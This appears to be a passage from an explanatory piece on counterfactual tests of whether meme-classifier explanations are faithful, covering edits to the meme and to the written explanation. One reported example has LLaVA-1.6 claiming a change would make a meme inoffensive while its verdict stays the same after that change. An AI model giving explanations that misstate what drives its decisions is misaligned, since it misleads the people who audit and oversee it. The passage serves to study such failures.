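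The same method works for explanations of what would change the verdict. In an example from Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6 classified a meme as offensive. Its explanation was that a particular change to the picture would make the meme inoffensive, but LLaVA's verdict stayed the same after that change. In the same example, a small edit did change the verdict of the classifier that CAuSE was explaining, and CAuSE's explanation changed with it. This is more direct evidence than the CCMR because the input was a real meme, but one example can't show how often this happens.

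When a system writes its explanation before the verdict, an analyst can also keep the meme fixed and change the explanation. Suppose IntMeme gives the skunk meme a score of 0.8 when it uses its own interpretation. The analyst could replace that interpretation with "The caption compliments someone's perfume" and run the classifier again. A drop to 0.2 would show that the decision depended heavily on the interpretation, while a drop to 0.78 would suggest that the classifier relied mostly on the meme. For ExPO-HM, the analyst could insert the new explanation and have the model generate the verdict from there.

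Changing the explanation to see whether the verdict changes doesn't work for ProKDA's yes-or-no verdicts, which involve no written explanation. For systems that do write one, a changed verdict still doesn't show what in the meme led the system to write the original explanation. To find that out, the analyst also has to change the meme.

These tests need explanations that are specific enough to be shown wrong. An analyst can test "Offensive because it presents Muslims as violent" by replacing the people in the picture or removing the reference to violence. With "Offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", the analyst would first have to guess which stereotype is involved before deciding what to replace.
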